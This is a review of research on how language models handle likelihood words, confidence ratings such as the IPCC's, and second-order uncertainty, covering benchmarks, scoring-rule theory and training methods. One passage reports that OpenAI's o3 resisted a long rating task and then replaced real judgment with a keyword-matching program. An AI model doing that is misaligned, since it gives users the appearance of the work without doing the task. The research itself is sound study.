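In real documents, likelihood words are attached to claims that a model may have information about. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether this information affects how models read the words. They showed 94 people and ten models statements of a person's belief, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets," and asked for the probability from that person's point of view.

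Nobody can check how many pets Maria's boss has, so readers' own opinions should not affect how they interpret a likelihood word in a sentence about it. On sentences like this, seven of the ten models matched the typical human interpretation better than individual people did on average. GPT-4's average answers were 4.6 points from the human averages, while an individual person's were 8.9 points away.

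The researchers then used easy trivia statements, half of them false. Someone who thinks it likely that the capital of Peru is Lima and someone who thinks it likely that the capital is Quito express the same probability, even though only the first is right. Across the six best models, the average answer was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap varied widely between words, reaching 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference. In a further check with 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models gave numbers 5.9 to 17.3 points lower for false statements.

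These models were mixing two first-order probabilities, the speaker's and their own. The same mistake can affect what models write. In June 2024 Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages with the same structure. In one, scientists believed it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change. In the other, scientists believed it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first claim, but for the second it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Someone who read only the headlines could not tell that both groups of scientists had expressed the same degree of belief, though an editor might welcome the caution of the second headline because the vaccine claim is false.

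All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show whether newer models still make this mistake. Petridis and colleagues also tested the expressions without any statements attached.

### Recovering the IPCC's confidence ratings

The main test of models on confidence ratings is ClimateX, a collection of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. In the report, each of these sentences ends with a rating, such as "(medium confidence)". In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) removed the ratings and asked models to supply them. They offered low, medium, high and very high as choices, and left out "very low" because it hardly appears in the published reports.

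The test set has 300 sentences. The IPCC rated its confidence in 50 of them as low, 100 as medium, 100 as high and 50 as very high. Random guessing would get 25% right, and always answering "medium" or always answering "high" would get 33.3%, the majority-class baseline. In June 2023, GPT-4 got 44.3% right, or 47.0% when the prompt included four solved examples. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists got 36.2%. A model from the company Cohere got 31% or 32%, slightly below the baseline.

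Lacombe and colleagues concluded that the models overrate confidence in statements that the IPCC rated low or medium. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 for low to 3 for very high and averaged the answers for each group of sentences.

| IPCC rating | Correct score | GPT-4's average | Volunteers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| high | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
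| very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

GPT-4's ratings were a full level too high for the first group and a full level too low for the last. Its average over the whole test was 1.60, close to the correct 1.50. It answered "medium" or "high" for nearly everything and recognised only 5 of the 50 low-confidence sentences. Anyone with little information who guesses near the middle will produce this pattern, so GPT-4's results only weakly suggest that it generally overrates evidence. Cohere's model did generally overrate evidence, with an average of about 2.2.

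GPT-3.5 may have recalled some correct answers from its training data, which ended after the first volume of the IPCC report came out but before the other two did. Without examples in the prompt, the model's average rating rose by 0.37 for each step up in the IPCC's rating on sentences from the first volume, but by only 0.18 on sentences from the others. Lacombe and colleagues think this strongly suggests recall, but they note that the volumes cover different subjects and that the model may have been trained on more writing about physical climate science, the subject of the first volume.

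### Newer models and longer reasoning

Scores had hardly changed two years later. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that the best model without internet search was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 48.7% on the same test set. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) reports a best score of 51.33% among four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.5-preview. That score would correspond to 154 correct answers out of 300.

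With 300 sentences, a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost six points, so neither result is clearly better than GPT-4's 47.0%. All three are well above 33.3%. But RoBERTa, a far smaller language model that the researchers trained on the other 7,794 sentences, did at least as well, with 53.7%. All of these models were released by mid-2025, so the scores may not describe current models.

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often limit its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lacombe and colleagues varied this limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model scored 41.7% with no reasoning and 45.0% with a limit of between 64 and 192 tokens. Its score fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, barely above the majority-class baseline, and was back to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens.

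The scores rose slightly, fell and then recovered as reasoning got longer, although the paper concludes that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration. The best and worst scores differ by 28 sentences out of 300, and some of that difference is probably chance, because the researchers tried many limits and these are the extremes. The change in the ratings is better evidence of harm. On average, they were 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens.

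A second dataset showed a similar pattern. The International Agency for Research on Cancer groups substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer in humans. Gemini 2.5 Flash put 66.9% of them in the correct group without reasoning, 62.4% with some reasoning, and 62.2% with the maximum. Random guessing among the five groups would score 20%, but the paper doesn't give the score from always choosing the most common group. The agency's labels also mix the two kinds of report, since "probably carcinogenic" sounds like a likelihood but names a category of evidence.

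OpenAI's o3 also confused confidence with likelihood. When Lacombe and colleagues gave it all 300 ClimateX sentences at once, it replied that the task was too long. After repeated requests, it wrote a short program that chose ratings by searching for certain words. The program rated a sentence "high" if it contained "very likely" and "low" if it contained "unlikely", even though scientists can have high confidence that something is unlikely. The program still scored 40.7%, more than the human volunteers. A model can therefore beat both baselines on ClimateX by using the IPCC's wording, without assessing any evidence.

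With internet search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that lack of access to evidence limits models more than weak reasoning does. But the IPCC's reports are online, with the rating printed at the end of each sentence, and the paper does not mention blocking them. The model may often have found the original sentence and copied its rating.

### Supplying the evidence

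A fairer way to test judgment is to give the model the evidence and ask for a rating. Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, collected 612 conclusions from the same IPCC report, each with the paragraphs of evidence leading up to it. Models rated the confidence in each conclusion as low, medium or high. In a comparison condition, they saw only the conclusion, its place in the report and the definitions of the levels.

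| | With the evidence | Without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |
| Always answering "high" | 55% | 55% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |

All three models did better with the evidence. But the IPCC rated about 55% of these conclusions "high", so the best model was only 11 points above a baseline that always answers "high". Without the evidence, the two reasoning models beat that baseline by only two or three points, which is within the margin of error for 612 conclusions, although Lu describes their scores as substantially above both baselines. GPT-4o's score with the evidence, 58%, is also within that margin of the baseline.

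Accuracy alone understates the models' performance, because always answering "high" never identifies a weak finding. Lu also reports macro-F1, which averages separate scores for the three levels, so that rare levels count as much as common ones. Always answering "high" gets a macro-F1 of 0.24, while DeepSeek-R1 gets 0.65 and GPT-4o gets 0.57 when given the evidence.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did better than GPT-4o, which does not. This seems to conflict with the finding that longer reasoning hurts, but Lu compared different models, whereas Lacombe and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning within one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lu's models also had several paragraphs of evidence to work through, while Gemini had only a single sentence and what it had learned in training, so more reasoning could not make up for the studies it lacked.

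Even this test does not require a model to assess research directly, because the paragraphs are the IPCC authors' own summaries. They contain hints such as "some studies find", so a model can do well by learning which phrases tend to come before which rating.

Lu also asked the models to write the conclusions themselves, with suitable confidence levels, and had GPT-4o grade the results. The three models' average marks for their choice of confidence level were nearly identical, ranging from 4.87 to 4.98. Yet when checked against known answers, the same models chose the wrong level at least a third of the time. High marks from a model are therefore poor evidence that a confidence rating is right.

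### Why the two sets of results cannot be compared

Good models assign likelihood words probabilities within a few points of the human average, but they recover only about half of the IPCC's confidence ratings from the sentence alone. The first result measures how well models interpret words, while the second depends on how much of a field's evidence they have learned, so the gap doesn't show that they do worse on confidence than on likelihood.

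Defining "unlikely" requires no knowledge of any event, because the word's meaning depends on how people use it. On ClimateX, a model could interpret "medium confidence" correctly and still fail because it lacks information about how many studies there are on rainfall in a particular region. Researchers could test both interpretation of the terms and knowledge of the evidence, for likelihood words as well as confidence ratings.

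| | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the term means | Ask what number "unlikely" stands for (Petridis, Tang, Belem and their colleagues) | Describe some evidence and ask for a rating (Lu comes closest) |
| What is known about the subject | Remove "very likely" from an IPCC sentence and ask for it back (none of these studies) | Remove "medium confidence" from an IPCC sentence and ask for it back (ClimateX) |

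Comparing the top left of this table with the bottom right changes two things at once. A fair comparison would stay within one row.

Confidence ratings are also scored differently from likelihood words. If people read "likely" as 70 on average and a model reads it as 75, the model is off by five points. But a model that answers "high" when the IPCC wrote "very high" is marked wrong, however close the two levels are. Human readers also score poorly under strict scoring, as they did in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues.

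Nobody knows what a good score on ClimateX would be, since even two IPCC teams can rate the same evidence differently. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that climate scientists might not do well on the test and that nobody has given it to them. If experts scored 60%, a model's score of 50% would seem fairly good.

None of these studies collected both a probability and a confidence rating from the same model on the same statements, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that models do worse on confidence than on probability.

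Tang and colleagues' question about heights could be adapted to test whether a model distinguishes likelihood from confidence, without requiring knowledge of climate science or any house style. In the original, 12 of 20 heights are below 99. A second version could describe 2,000 heights, of which 1,200 are below 99. The probability that the next height is below 99 is about 60% in both versions, so the likelihood word should stay the same. But the confidence rating should rise because, starting from a uniform prior, the central 95% range for the share of heights below 99 narrows from about 0.38 to 0.78 in the first version to about 0.58 to 0.62 in the second. A model that changed the likelihood word or kept the same confidence rating would fail the test.

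### Phrases such as "I'm confident" in model answers

A larger body of research examines the phrases models use in their own answers, such as "I'm confident", "I think" and "perhaps". These papers measure answer confidence, the probability that the model's answer is correct.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked people to rate how confident thousands of hedged answers sounded, from 0 to 100. They used the ratings to train a small program that scores the confidence of any hedged answer, then compared its scores for language models' answers to factual questions with whether those answers were right. On one set of short questions, the wording of GPT-5-mini's answers had a calibration error of 0.48, meaning that the confidence it conveyed was roughly 48 percentage points away from the share of answers that were correct. The error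 fell to 0.34 when the model was instructed to hedge if unsure, and to 0.29 when it stated its confidence as a number instead.

Tao and colleagues also measured whether correct answers sounded more confident than wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On another set of questions, GPT-5-mini scored 0.57 with its ordinary wording, 0.67 with the instruction to hedge and 0.79 when it stated its confidence as a number. These findings are useful for deciding whether to believe an answer, but they don't address confidence in a probability, because each answer was a claim that is right or wrong, not a probability estimate.

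A model might use hedging phrases differently from people and still use them consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

1. The model answers a question, using at most one hedging phrase in each sentence.
2. The researchers ask the same question several more times.
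3. For each sentence in the first answer, they work out the share of the new answers that do not contradict it. If the model wrote "I think it was 1912" and eight of ten new answers are compatible with that, the share is 0.8.
4. They average these shares over all the sentences that contain the same phrase. The result is the internal confidence that goes with "I think" for that model and that set of questions.

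Each phrase's average was fairly stable within a set of questions. When the researchers used it to predict the share for new sentences, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 for sentences from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 for sentences from a different set. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so a reader learned little from seeing a model write "perhaps" instead of "probably".

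Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order across sets of questions, but largely because unhedged sentences usually ranked highest. Whether a model hedged was more informative than which phrase it used to hedge. Without unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

Agreement between repeated answers differs from confidence in a probability. A model that gives coin B a 0.5 chance of heads will probably do so every time it is asked. Those answers don't contradict one another, so Liu and Cohan's method would give the statement the highest possible confidence. Coin A's 0.5 would get the same score, although one figure rests on 1,000 tosses and the other on none.

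Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, assign each likelihood phrase a value based on how often answers containing it are correct. They first scored answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 using a table of how people interpret 115 phrases. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

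The researchers then replaced the human values with values fitted to each model's record of right and wrong answers. If "very likely" was the only likelihood phrase in every answer where a model used it, and 60% of those answers were correct, its fitted value would be near 0.6. The method also keeps the values of similar phrases close together, because some phrases are too rare to estimate alone. The fitted values predicted correctness better than other methods that use a single answer. But they depend on the questions as well as the words, so a model that used "very likely" in the same way on an easy test and a hard one would get a different value for it on each.

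None of these methods can handle a sentence that reports both a probability and confidence in that probability. For example, a model might write, "The river will very likely run dry next summer, but I have low confidence in that forecast." Liu and Cohan discard sentences with more than one hedging phrase. Tao and colleagues' program would return a single number for the whole sentence. Duan and colleagues average the values of all the phrases in an answer, because experiments suggest that listeners do much the same when they hear two probability terms together. If "very likely" had a value of 0.9 and "low confidence" 0.3, the sentence would score 0.6. A forecast that the river will "probably" run dry would get the same score if "probably" had a value of 0.6.

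## Why outcomes teach probabilities more readily than confidence

A developer who wants a language model to report both a probability and its confidence in that probability needs a way to grade each report. Probabilities are easy to grade. The developer collects questions with known answers, scores each forecast with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and adjusts the model to improve its average score. This approach fails for confidence because scoring one outcome per question does not reward a wide distribution over probabilities more than a narrow one with the same average.

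### Scoring a single toss

Suppose forecasters report a whole curve over a coin's chance of heads, and a rule gives each report R a penalty once the coin lands. The penalty is L(R, heads) or L(R, tails), and lower is better. Let m be the average of the curve the forecaster really believes, which is also their probability of heads. The expected penalty for submitting R is then

m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails).

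This formula depends on the forecaster's real curve only through its average. That average is 0.5 both for coin A, with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, and for coin B, with no tosses. Any given report therefore has the same expected penalty for both coins, so a report that is best for one is also best for the other. If the rule is the Brier score of the curve's average, the narrow curve and the flat curve both score 0.25, so reporting the width honestly neither improves nor worsens the score.

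Some machine-learning methods let the curve's width affect the score. One averages the Brier score over the whole curve, which gives the ordinary score plus the curve's variance. On a toss of coin B, the flat curve would score 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333, while coin A's narrow curve would score 0.250. Someone who knows nothing about coin B would therefore get a better score by pretending to have seen 1,000 tosses, and a still better one by claiming to know its exact chance of heads.

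To discourage such claims, designers add a second penalty for moving away from the flat curve, multiplied by a constant λ. With the usual measure of distance between distributions and a small λ, the best report for either coin is a bell-shaped curve around 0.5 with a variance of about λ/2. If λ is 0.01, its central 95% range runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. The designer's choice of λ sets this width, and the 1,000 tosses don't affect it.

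### The result of Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman

Earlier work had found this fault in particular scoring methods. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to show that it is general. They assume that a learner reports a distribution over probabilities and that the loss (the penalty) compares this report with one observed outcome. A rule is proper if no false report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, and strictly proper if every false report has a higher expected loss. They conclude that no strictly proper rule seems to exist for these second-order reports.

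Their theorem for outcomes that fall into categories covers two kinds of loss:

- Some losses always favour the report whose average gave more probability to what happened, which encourages narrow curves. The proof compares an honest report that gives an event a small probability with a false report that the event is impossible, and argues that the false report can have the lower expected loss.
- Other losses sometimes favour a report whose average gave less probability to what happened, as can occur when a loss rewards flat curves. If there are only two possible outcomes, the theorem's conditions imply that one report beats another whichever outcome occurs. Anyone who honestly believes the losing report should submit the winning one.

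The theorem states that no loss of either kind is proper, which is too strong. The Brier score of a curve's average is a loss of the first kind, and it is proper because no false report beats an honest one under it. It is not strictly proper, because every curve with the same average does equally well. The formula for a single toss is enough to prove the weaker conclusion that no loss of either kind is strictly proper. It applies to any loss that compares a report with one outcome, including cases outside the theorem, which Bengs and colleagues acknowledge is not exhaustive.

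They prove a similar theorem for numerical outcomes and show that it applies to deep evidential regression, a method that trains a network to output a distribution over bell curves. They argue that a distribution over probabilities should be graded against a sample of probabilities, but these losses grade it against outcomes, which are all the data contain. No such sample can exist for a single case, because the case has just one true probability. They infer that learning about second-order uncertainty has to start from a prior.

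A forecaster can still calculate confidence without receiving a score for it, as in the coin example, where a flat prior and 1,000 tosses produce coin A's narrow curve. The result does not apply if somebody later reveals the true probability. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a survey of ways to obtain experts' prior beliefs, points out that ordinary scoring rules work for an unknown quantity if that quantity is treated as the outcome. For example, if a dealer will open an urn and count the marbles, a forecaster's distribution over the share of red ones can be scored against the count.

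*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an experiment of this type. People earn money for stating a probability within three percentage points of the correct one, which the experimenter knows. They then report how likely they are to be that close, under a payment rule that makes honesty the best choice. People do best by stating the figure they are most confident in, which may differ from their average. For coin B after ten straight heads, the average is 0.917, but the best answer is 0.97, because the range from 0.94 to 1 contains 49% of the forecaster's belief, more than any other range of that width.

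A developer could train a model in the same way on simulated coins and urns. The model might then learn to judge confidence well for those but still judge it badly for elections.

### Two tosses of the same coin

The simplest way to get more information is to toss the coin again. The probability that the next two tosses both land heads is 0.250 for coin A and 0.333 for coin B. Both are ordinary probabilities of events, so we can grade them with a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who treated coin B like coin A and said 0.250 would have an expected Brier score of 0.229, compared with 0.222 for one who said 0.333.

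The difference is so small that it becomes clear only over many coins. Of a thousand coins like A, about 250 would land heads twice. Of a thousand like B, whose chances of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 333 would.

The probability of two heads is the square of the curve's average plus its variance, which for coin B is 0.25 + 0.083. Pairs of tosses are therefore enough to estimate the curve's variance but not its full shape. For example, a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.211 or 0.789 has the same average and variance as coin B, so every result of two tosses has the same probability for both coins. The same is true of three tosses. With four tosses, the probability of all heads is 0.200 for coin B and 0.194 for the other coin.

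The two-toss example also limits how far the single-toss argument applies to language models. A model trained on text learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If the text includes long records of coin tosses, the model must learn how far each toss should change the next forecast to predict them well, which depends on second-order uncertainty. The single-toss argument applies most directly to later training in which a model forecasts many separate events and receives one score for each.

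### Learning from pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turned the two-toss idea into a training method that works for questions more than one person can answer.

1. Two people independently answer the same question.
2. The model learns to predict one person's answer from the question alone, and the other person's from the question and the first answer.
3. Later, the researchers give the trained model one of its own possible answers as if a person had given it. They measure how much this raises the model's probability that a second person would give the same answer.

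They compare the second step to letting a student peek at someone else's answer. A student who already knows how people answer gains nothing from peeking. If p is the model's probability for an answer and p′ is its probability after seeing one person give that answer, the variance of the true probability is p × (p′ − p). For heads on coin B, this is 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.5) = 0.083. For coin A, it is about 0.00025.

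Johnson and colleagues prove that a model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated will also be "second-order calibrated", meaning that among all the cases the model cannot tell apart, the true probabilities have the average and variance that the model gives. This guarantees that for at least 95% of coins like A, the true chance of heads is within 0.07 of one half. For coins like B, the same formula gives a distance greater than 1, which rules out no possible chance of heads.

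The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by at least 50 people. They used the share of people who chose a label as its true probability. Every method trained on two labels per photograph, but the pair-trained networks learned to predict the two together, while the others treated them as separate examples. In a harder version of the task, the researchers added categories and scrambled the middle of each image.

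| Method | Predicted squared error | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair training | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Same type of network without pairs | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Eight networks, using their disagreement | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The predicted error is each method's own estimate of how far its probabilities are from the true ones. With pair training, this estimate was almost exactly right on both tasks. The eight networks disagreed no more on the harder task than on the ordinary one, although their actual error nearly tripled. Evidential deep learning, which uses a loss of the kind that Bengs and colleagues criticise, underestimated its error by a factor of about eight on the ordinary task. Pair training didn't reduce accuracy, as this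 type of network identified 94.9% of the photographs correctly with and without pairs.

In a second test, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch to make true statements about the digits of π. Many replies to a question about one digit are acceptable, such as "That's an even number" or a spelling of its name, so the model can give a particular reply a low probability even when it has learned the digit. The researchers divided the probability the model gave each reply by the probability it gave that reply after being shown the same reply from someone else. If a reply's probability rises from 10% to 20%, the ratio is 0.5, and the theory implies that at most half of such replies are false.

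The share of false replies was usually within this limit. Discarding replies with poor ratios also removed false ones at least as well as the common alternatives. The ratio was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it exceeded 10,000, mostly when the reply was garbled. The model had only 19 million parameters and a very narrow subject, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work in a general chatbot.

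### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from pairs of answers to any number. Its main example is a model that gives a 50% probability that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-rays with this probability may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not, with the model unable to tell them apart. If one doctor labels each X-ray, half the labels will be "cast" in either case. If two doctors label each X-ray independently, they will disagree about half of the ambiguous ones and none of the clear ones.

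In this approach, a model predicts a mixture of probabilities, such as "half of these cases have a probability of 0 and half have a probability of 1". The model is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities form that mixture across all the cases that receive the same prediction. With k labels per case, researchers can check an approximate version, which guarantees good estimates of the mixture's average, variance and higher moments, up to the kth. The bound on the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

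Two labels per case are enough to estimate the average randomness of a group of cases. A common measure of the randomness in a yes-or-no case is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Two independent doctors disagree about a case with probability 2p(1 − p), so doubling the rate of disagreement across the group gives its average randomness. The rest of the model's uncertainty comes from its failure to tell the cases apart.

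Ahdritz and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H. They trained a network on 45,000 photographs with one label each, corrected its predictions using half of a set of photographs with many labels each, and tested it on the other half. Its estimates of how much people disagreed became more accurate as the number of labels per photograph rose, with a clear gain from using more than two. Photographs with mainly epistemic uncertainty were often close crops or views from odd angles, which people could still identify easily. Those with mainly aleatoric uncertainty were often blurred or ambiguous.

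These experiments are good evidence that the form of the training data matters, especially since Johnson and colleagues gave every method the same labels. But the labels are people's opinions. If two doctors misread an X-ray in the same way, their labels will agree, and a model trained on those labels would be confident in the wrong answer.

### Events that happen once

A governor's election has only one result, so nobody can collect a second independent outcome for the same question. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in medicine, where a patient's health outcome occurs only once. They argue that no method can avoid this limit if each case has only one label and the model cannot distinguish the cases within a group.

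A developer could ask two forecasters about the election, but the model would then learn how much forecasters disagree. The developer could also pair this election with a similar one, but their true probabilities might be quite different, and the variance would depend on which elections the developer considered similar. A large model can supply as many answers as a smaller one needs for training, but the smaller model would then learn the large model's probabilities, including any mistakes in them.

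### Scoring predicted revisions

A forecaster can still be tested on how much they expect their own probability to change. Responsiveness to new information is the third meaning of confidence in Friedman and Zeckhauser's scheme. *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2018) shows how to reward honest predictions of this kind when the event happens only once.

Suppose a forecaster can take either 60 for certain or a ticket that pays 100 for correctly calling a coin's next toss after privately seeing one trial toss. With coin B, the trial raises the chance of a correct call to two thirds, so the ticket is worth 66.7 and the forecaster should take it. With coin A, the ticket is worth only 50.05, so the forecaster should take the 60. The choice shows that a forecaster with coin B expects to learn more from the trial than one with coin A, although both give heads a probability of 0.5.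 Nobody else needs to see the trial toss.

A single choice can distinguish only some beliefs from others. In the full method, the forecaster first reports a distribution over the probabilities they might hold later, and then reports the probability they reach. The organiser picks one of many such choices at random, uses the reports to make it for the forecaster, and pays out when the outcome is known. Chambers and Lambert prove that honest reports have a strictly higher expected payment than any others. This doesn't conflict with the single-toss argument, because the payment depends on a later report as well as the outcome.

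Chambers and Lambert's method gives forecasters no incentive to misstate their second report, because a false one lowers their expected payment. If a simpler method just compared the predicted revision with the actual one, forecasters could cheat by predicting no change and then repeating their first report. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) reaches a related conclusion about hiring, that contracts based on predictions can separate experts from non-experts when the experts' skill is in acquiring information and refining their beliefs.

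Comparing revisions with Brier scores over many questions also gives a rough check. If a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated and make full use of what they know, the average squared revision equals the average improvement in the Brier score. For coin B, one trial toss moves the probability up or down by 1/6, so the squared revision is 0.028, and the expected Brier score falls by the same amount, from 0.250 to 0.222. A forecaster who repeatedly makes large revisions without this improvement is reacting to noise.

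AI forecasters that search for information can produce the records needed for this. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks the probabilities that two such systems recorded during their research. One gave a probability of 0.98 that a price would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had found a daily high of $189.33. After reading the timing rules more closely, it lowered the figure to 0.58 and eventually to 0.45. The other first put the probability that a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun" at 0.04. It raised the figure to 0.95 after finding, among other things, a high price for "yes" on the betting site Polymarket, and the answer was yes.

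A system that had said that either early figure was settled would have been badly wrong. But a good record on such predictions would be evidence only about responsiveness, not about the other two kinds of confidence.

### Other possible causes

These explanations apply only if models do worse on confidence than on probabilities, which the tests in the previous section neither confirm nor refute. Only the single-outcome argument has a proof, and that proof does not show what causes any particular language model's errors. The table gives the status of each explanation and an experiment that could isolate it.

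| Possible cause | Status | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives one outcome per question | Proved as a limit on scoring; supported by the image tests; conjecture for large language models | Train two copies of a model on the same coins, one copy with single tosses and the other with pairs |
| Training text rarely separates the two reports | Conjecture | Give one copy extra text that states a probability and confidence in it separately |
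| Preference training discourages hedging | Conjecture for confidence in a probability | Test the same model before and after preference training |
| The model has poor access to its own internal state | Conjecture for confidence in a probability | Compare its stated confidence with how far its forecasts move when evidence arrives |

Training text is a plausible explanation because writers often use "confidence" to mean a probability. *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale, 2026), a set of summer-school slides, uses the word for answer confidence. A model that learned the word from machine-learning papers would have learned the same meaning. OpenAI's o3 made a similar mistake when it wrote a program that treated "very likely" as a sign of high confidence.

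Missing information may explain more of the models' errors than confusion about terms. On ClimateX, RoBERTa did only slightly better than the best general models without internet search, even though it was trained on thousands of correctly labelled sentences. In Lu's test, GPT-4o did much better when it was given the evidence.

Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that people, or other models acting as judges, rate highly. If judges prefer answers that sound sure, the model may learn to leave out expressions of doubt. Tao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since GPT-5-mini's wording matched its accuracy better once they told it to hedge when unsure. But the model's ordinary style could also come from the text it was first trained on, and the researchers measured only confidence in answers.

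Judges may also be unable to tell a good confidence rating from a bad one, as GPT-4o's near-perfect marks in Lu's study suggest. Training on such grades would do little to improve a model's confidence ratings, even if the judge did not penalize hedging.

The fourth explanation is that a model may process information about how settled an estimate is without being able to report it. For answer confidence, at least, the model's ordinary wording leaves out some of the available information. GPT-5-mini's numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its phrasing did. Johnson and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the model's probabilities instead of asking the model to describe it, which avoids the problem.

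### Does a model update like a Bayesian?

A model's successive predictions can reveal second-order uncertainty that is missing from its written answers. If a model processes a list of coin tosses as a Bayesian forecaster would, its predictions should have three properties.

- The order of the tosses should not matter. Three heads followed by a tail should lead to the same forecast as a tail followed by three heads.
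- The model should not expect its forecast to rise or fall on average. After three heads and a tail, a forecaster who started with a flat curve gives heads a probability of 0.667. Another head would raise this to 0.714 and a tail would lower it to 0.571, and the weighted average of the two is again 0.667. A model that would move to 0.75 or 0.60 has an average of 0.70, so it should already have said 0.70.
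- Each new toss should matter less as the record grows, so one more head should move the forecast far more for coin B than for coin A.

A model that fails these checks has no consistent distribution behind its forecasts, so it can't describe one accurately, however it is asked. If it passes them but gives both coins the same confidence rating, it has learned the difference between the coins but fails to report it as a difference in confidence.

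News about real events is harder to use because no formula gives the correct revision. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) proposes EvolveCast, a test that uses human forecasters as the standard. It compares the change in a model's probability after the model reads a news item with the change in human forecasts. If people move from 40% to 55% and the model moves from 40% to 45%, the model has moved ten points too little by this standard. People can also overreact or underreact to news, so agreement with them is weaker evidence of sound updating than passing the checks on coins.

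## Asking a model how sure it is of a probability

A language model asked for a probability and a range around it will usually give both, but the range helps only if it is wide when the probability has little support and narrow when it has a lot. Yang, Muandet and colleagues developed prompts to elicit such ranges in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (2026). They suspect that earlier methods failed partly because they made models express all their uncertainty as one number.

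### Betting prices and probability ranges

The method combines de Finetti's view of a probability as a fair betting price with intervals of lower and upper probabilities.

1. The model lists the candidate answers, unless the question already supplies them.
2. For each answer, the model gives the highest price it would pay for a bet that pays $1 if the answer is correct. The prices must add up to exactly $1.
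3. A program checks the prices and repeats the request until they follow the rules. It then calculates their entropy, or spread, in bits. This is the first-order score.
4. A different prompt asks for two probabilities for each answer. The lower probability is the smallest value the model considers plausible, and the upper probability is the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities may not add up to more than 1.
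5. The program subtracts the sum of the lower probabilities from 1. The result is the second-order score for the whole question.

The table shows two cases with the same prices.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in both cases | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.52 bits |
| Lower probabilities, first case | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 |
| Lower probabilities, second case | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |

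The first-order score is the same in both cases, but the model assigns 70% of its belief to particular answers in the first and 10% in the second, leaving the rest unassigned.

The method also distinguishes coin A, with its 1,000 tosses, from the untossed coin B. Suppose a model prices heads and tails at $0.50 each for both coins and uses the central 95% ranges from the first section. For coin A, the lower probabilities of heads and tails are both about 0.47, so the second-order score is 0.06. For coin B, they are both 0.025, so the score is 0.95.

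The score is an upper bound on the quantity that Yang and colleagues really want, which is the largest gap between the upper and lower probabilities of any answer or combination of answers. For any combination A, the upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of everything outside A. The gap is therefore

upper(A) − lower(A) = 1 − lower(not A) − lower(A).

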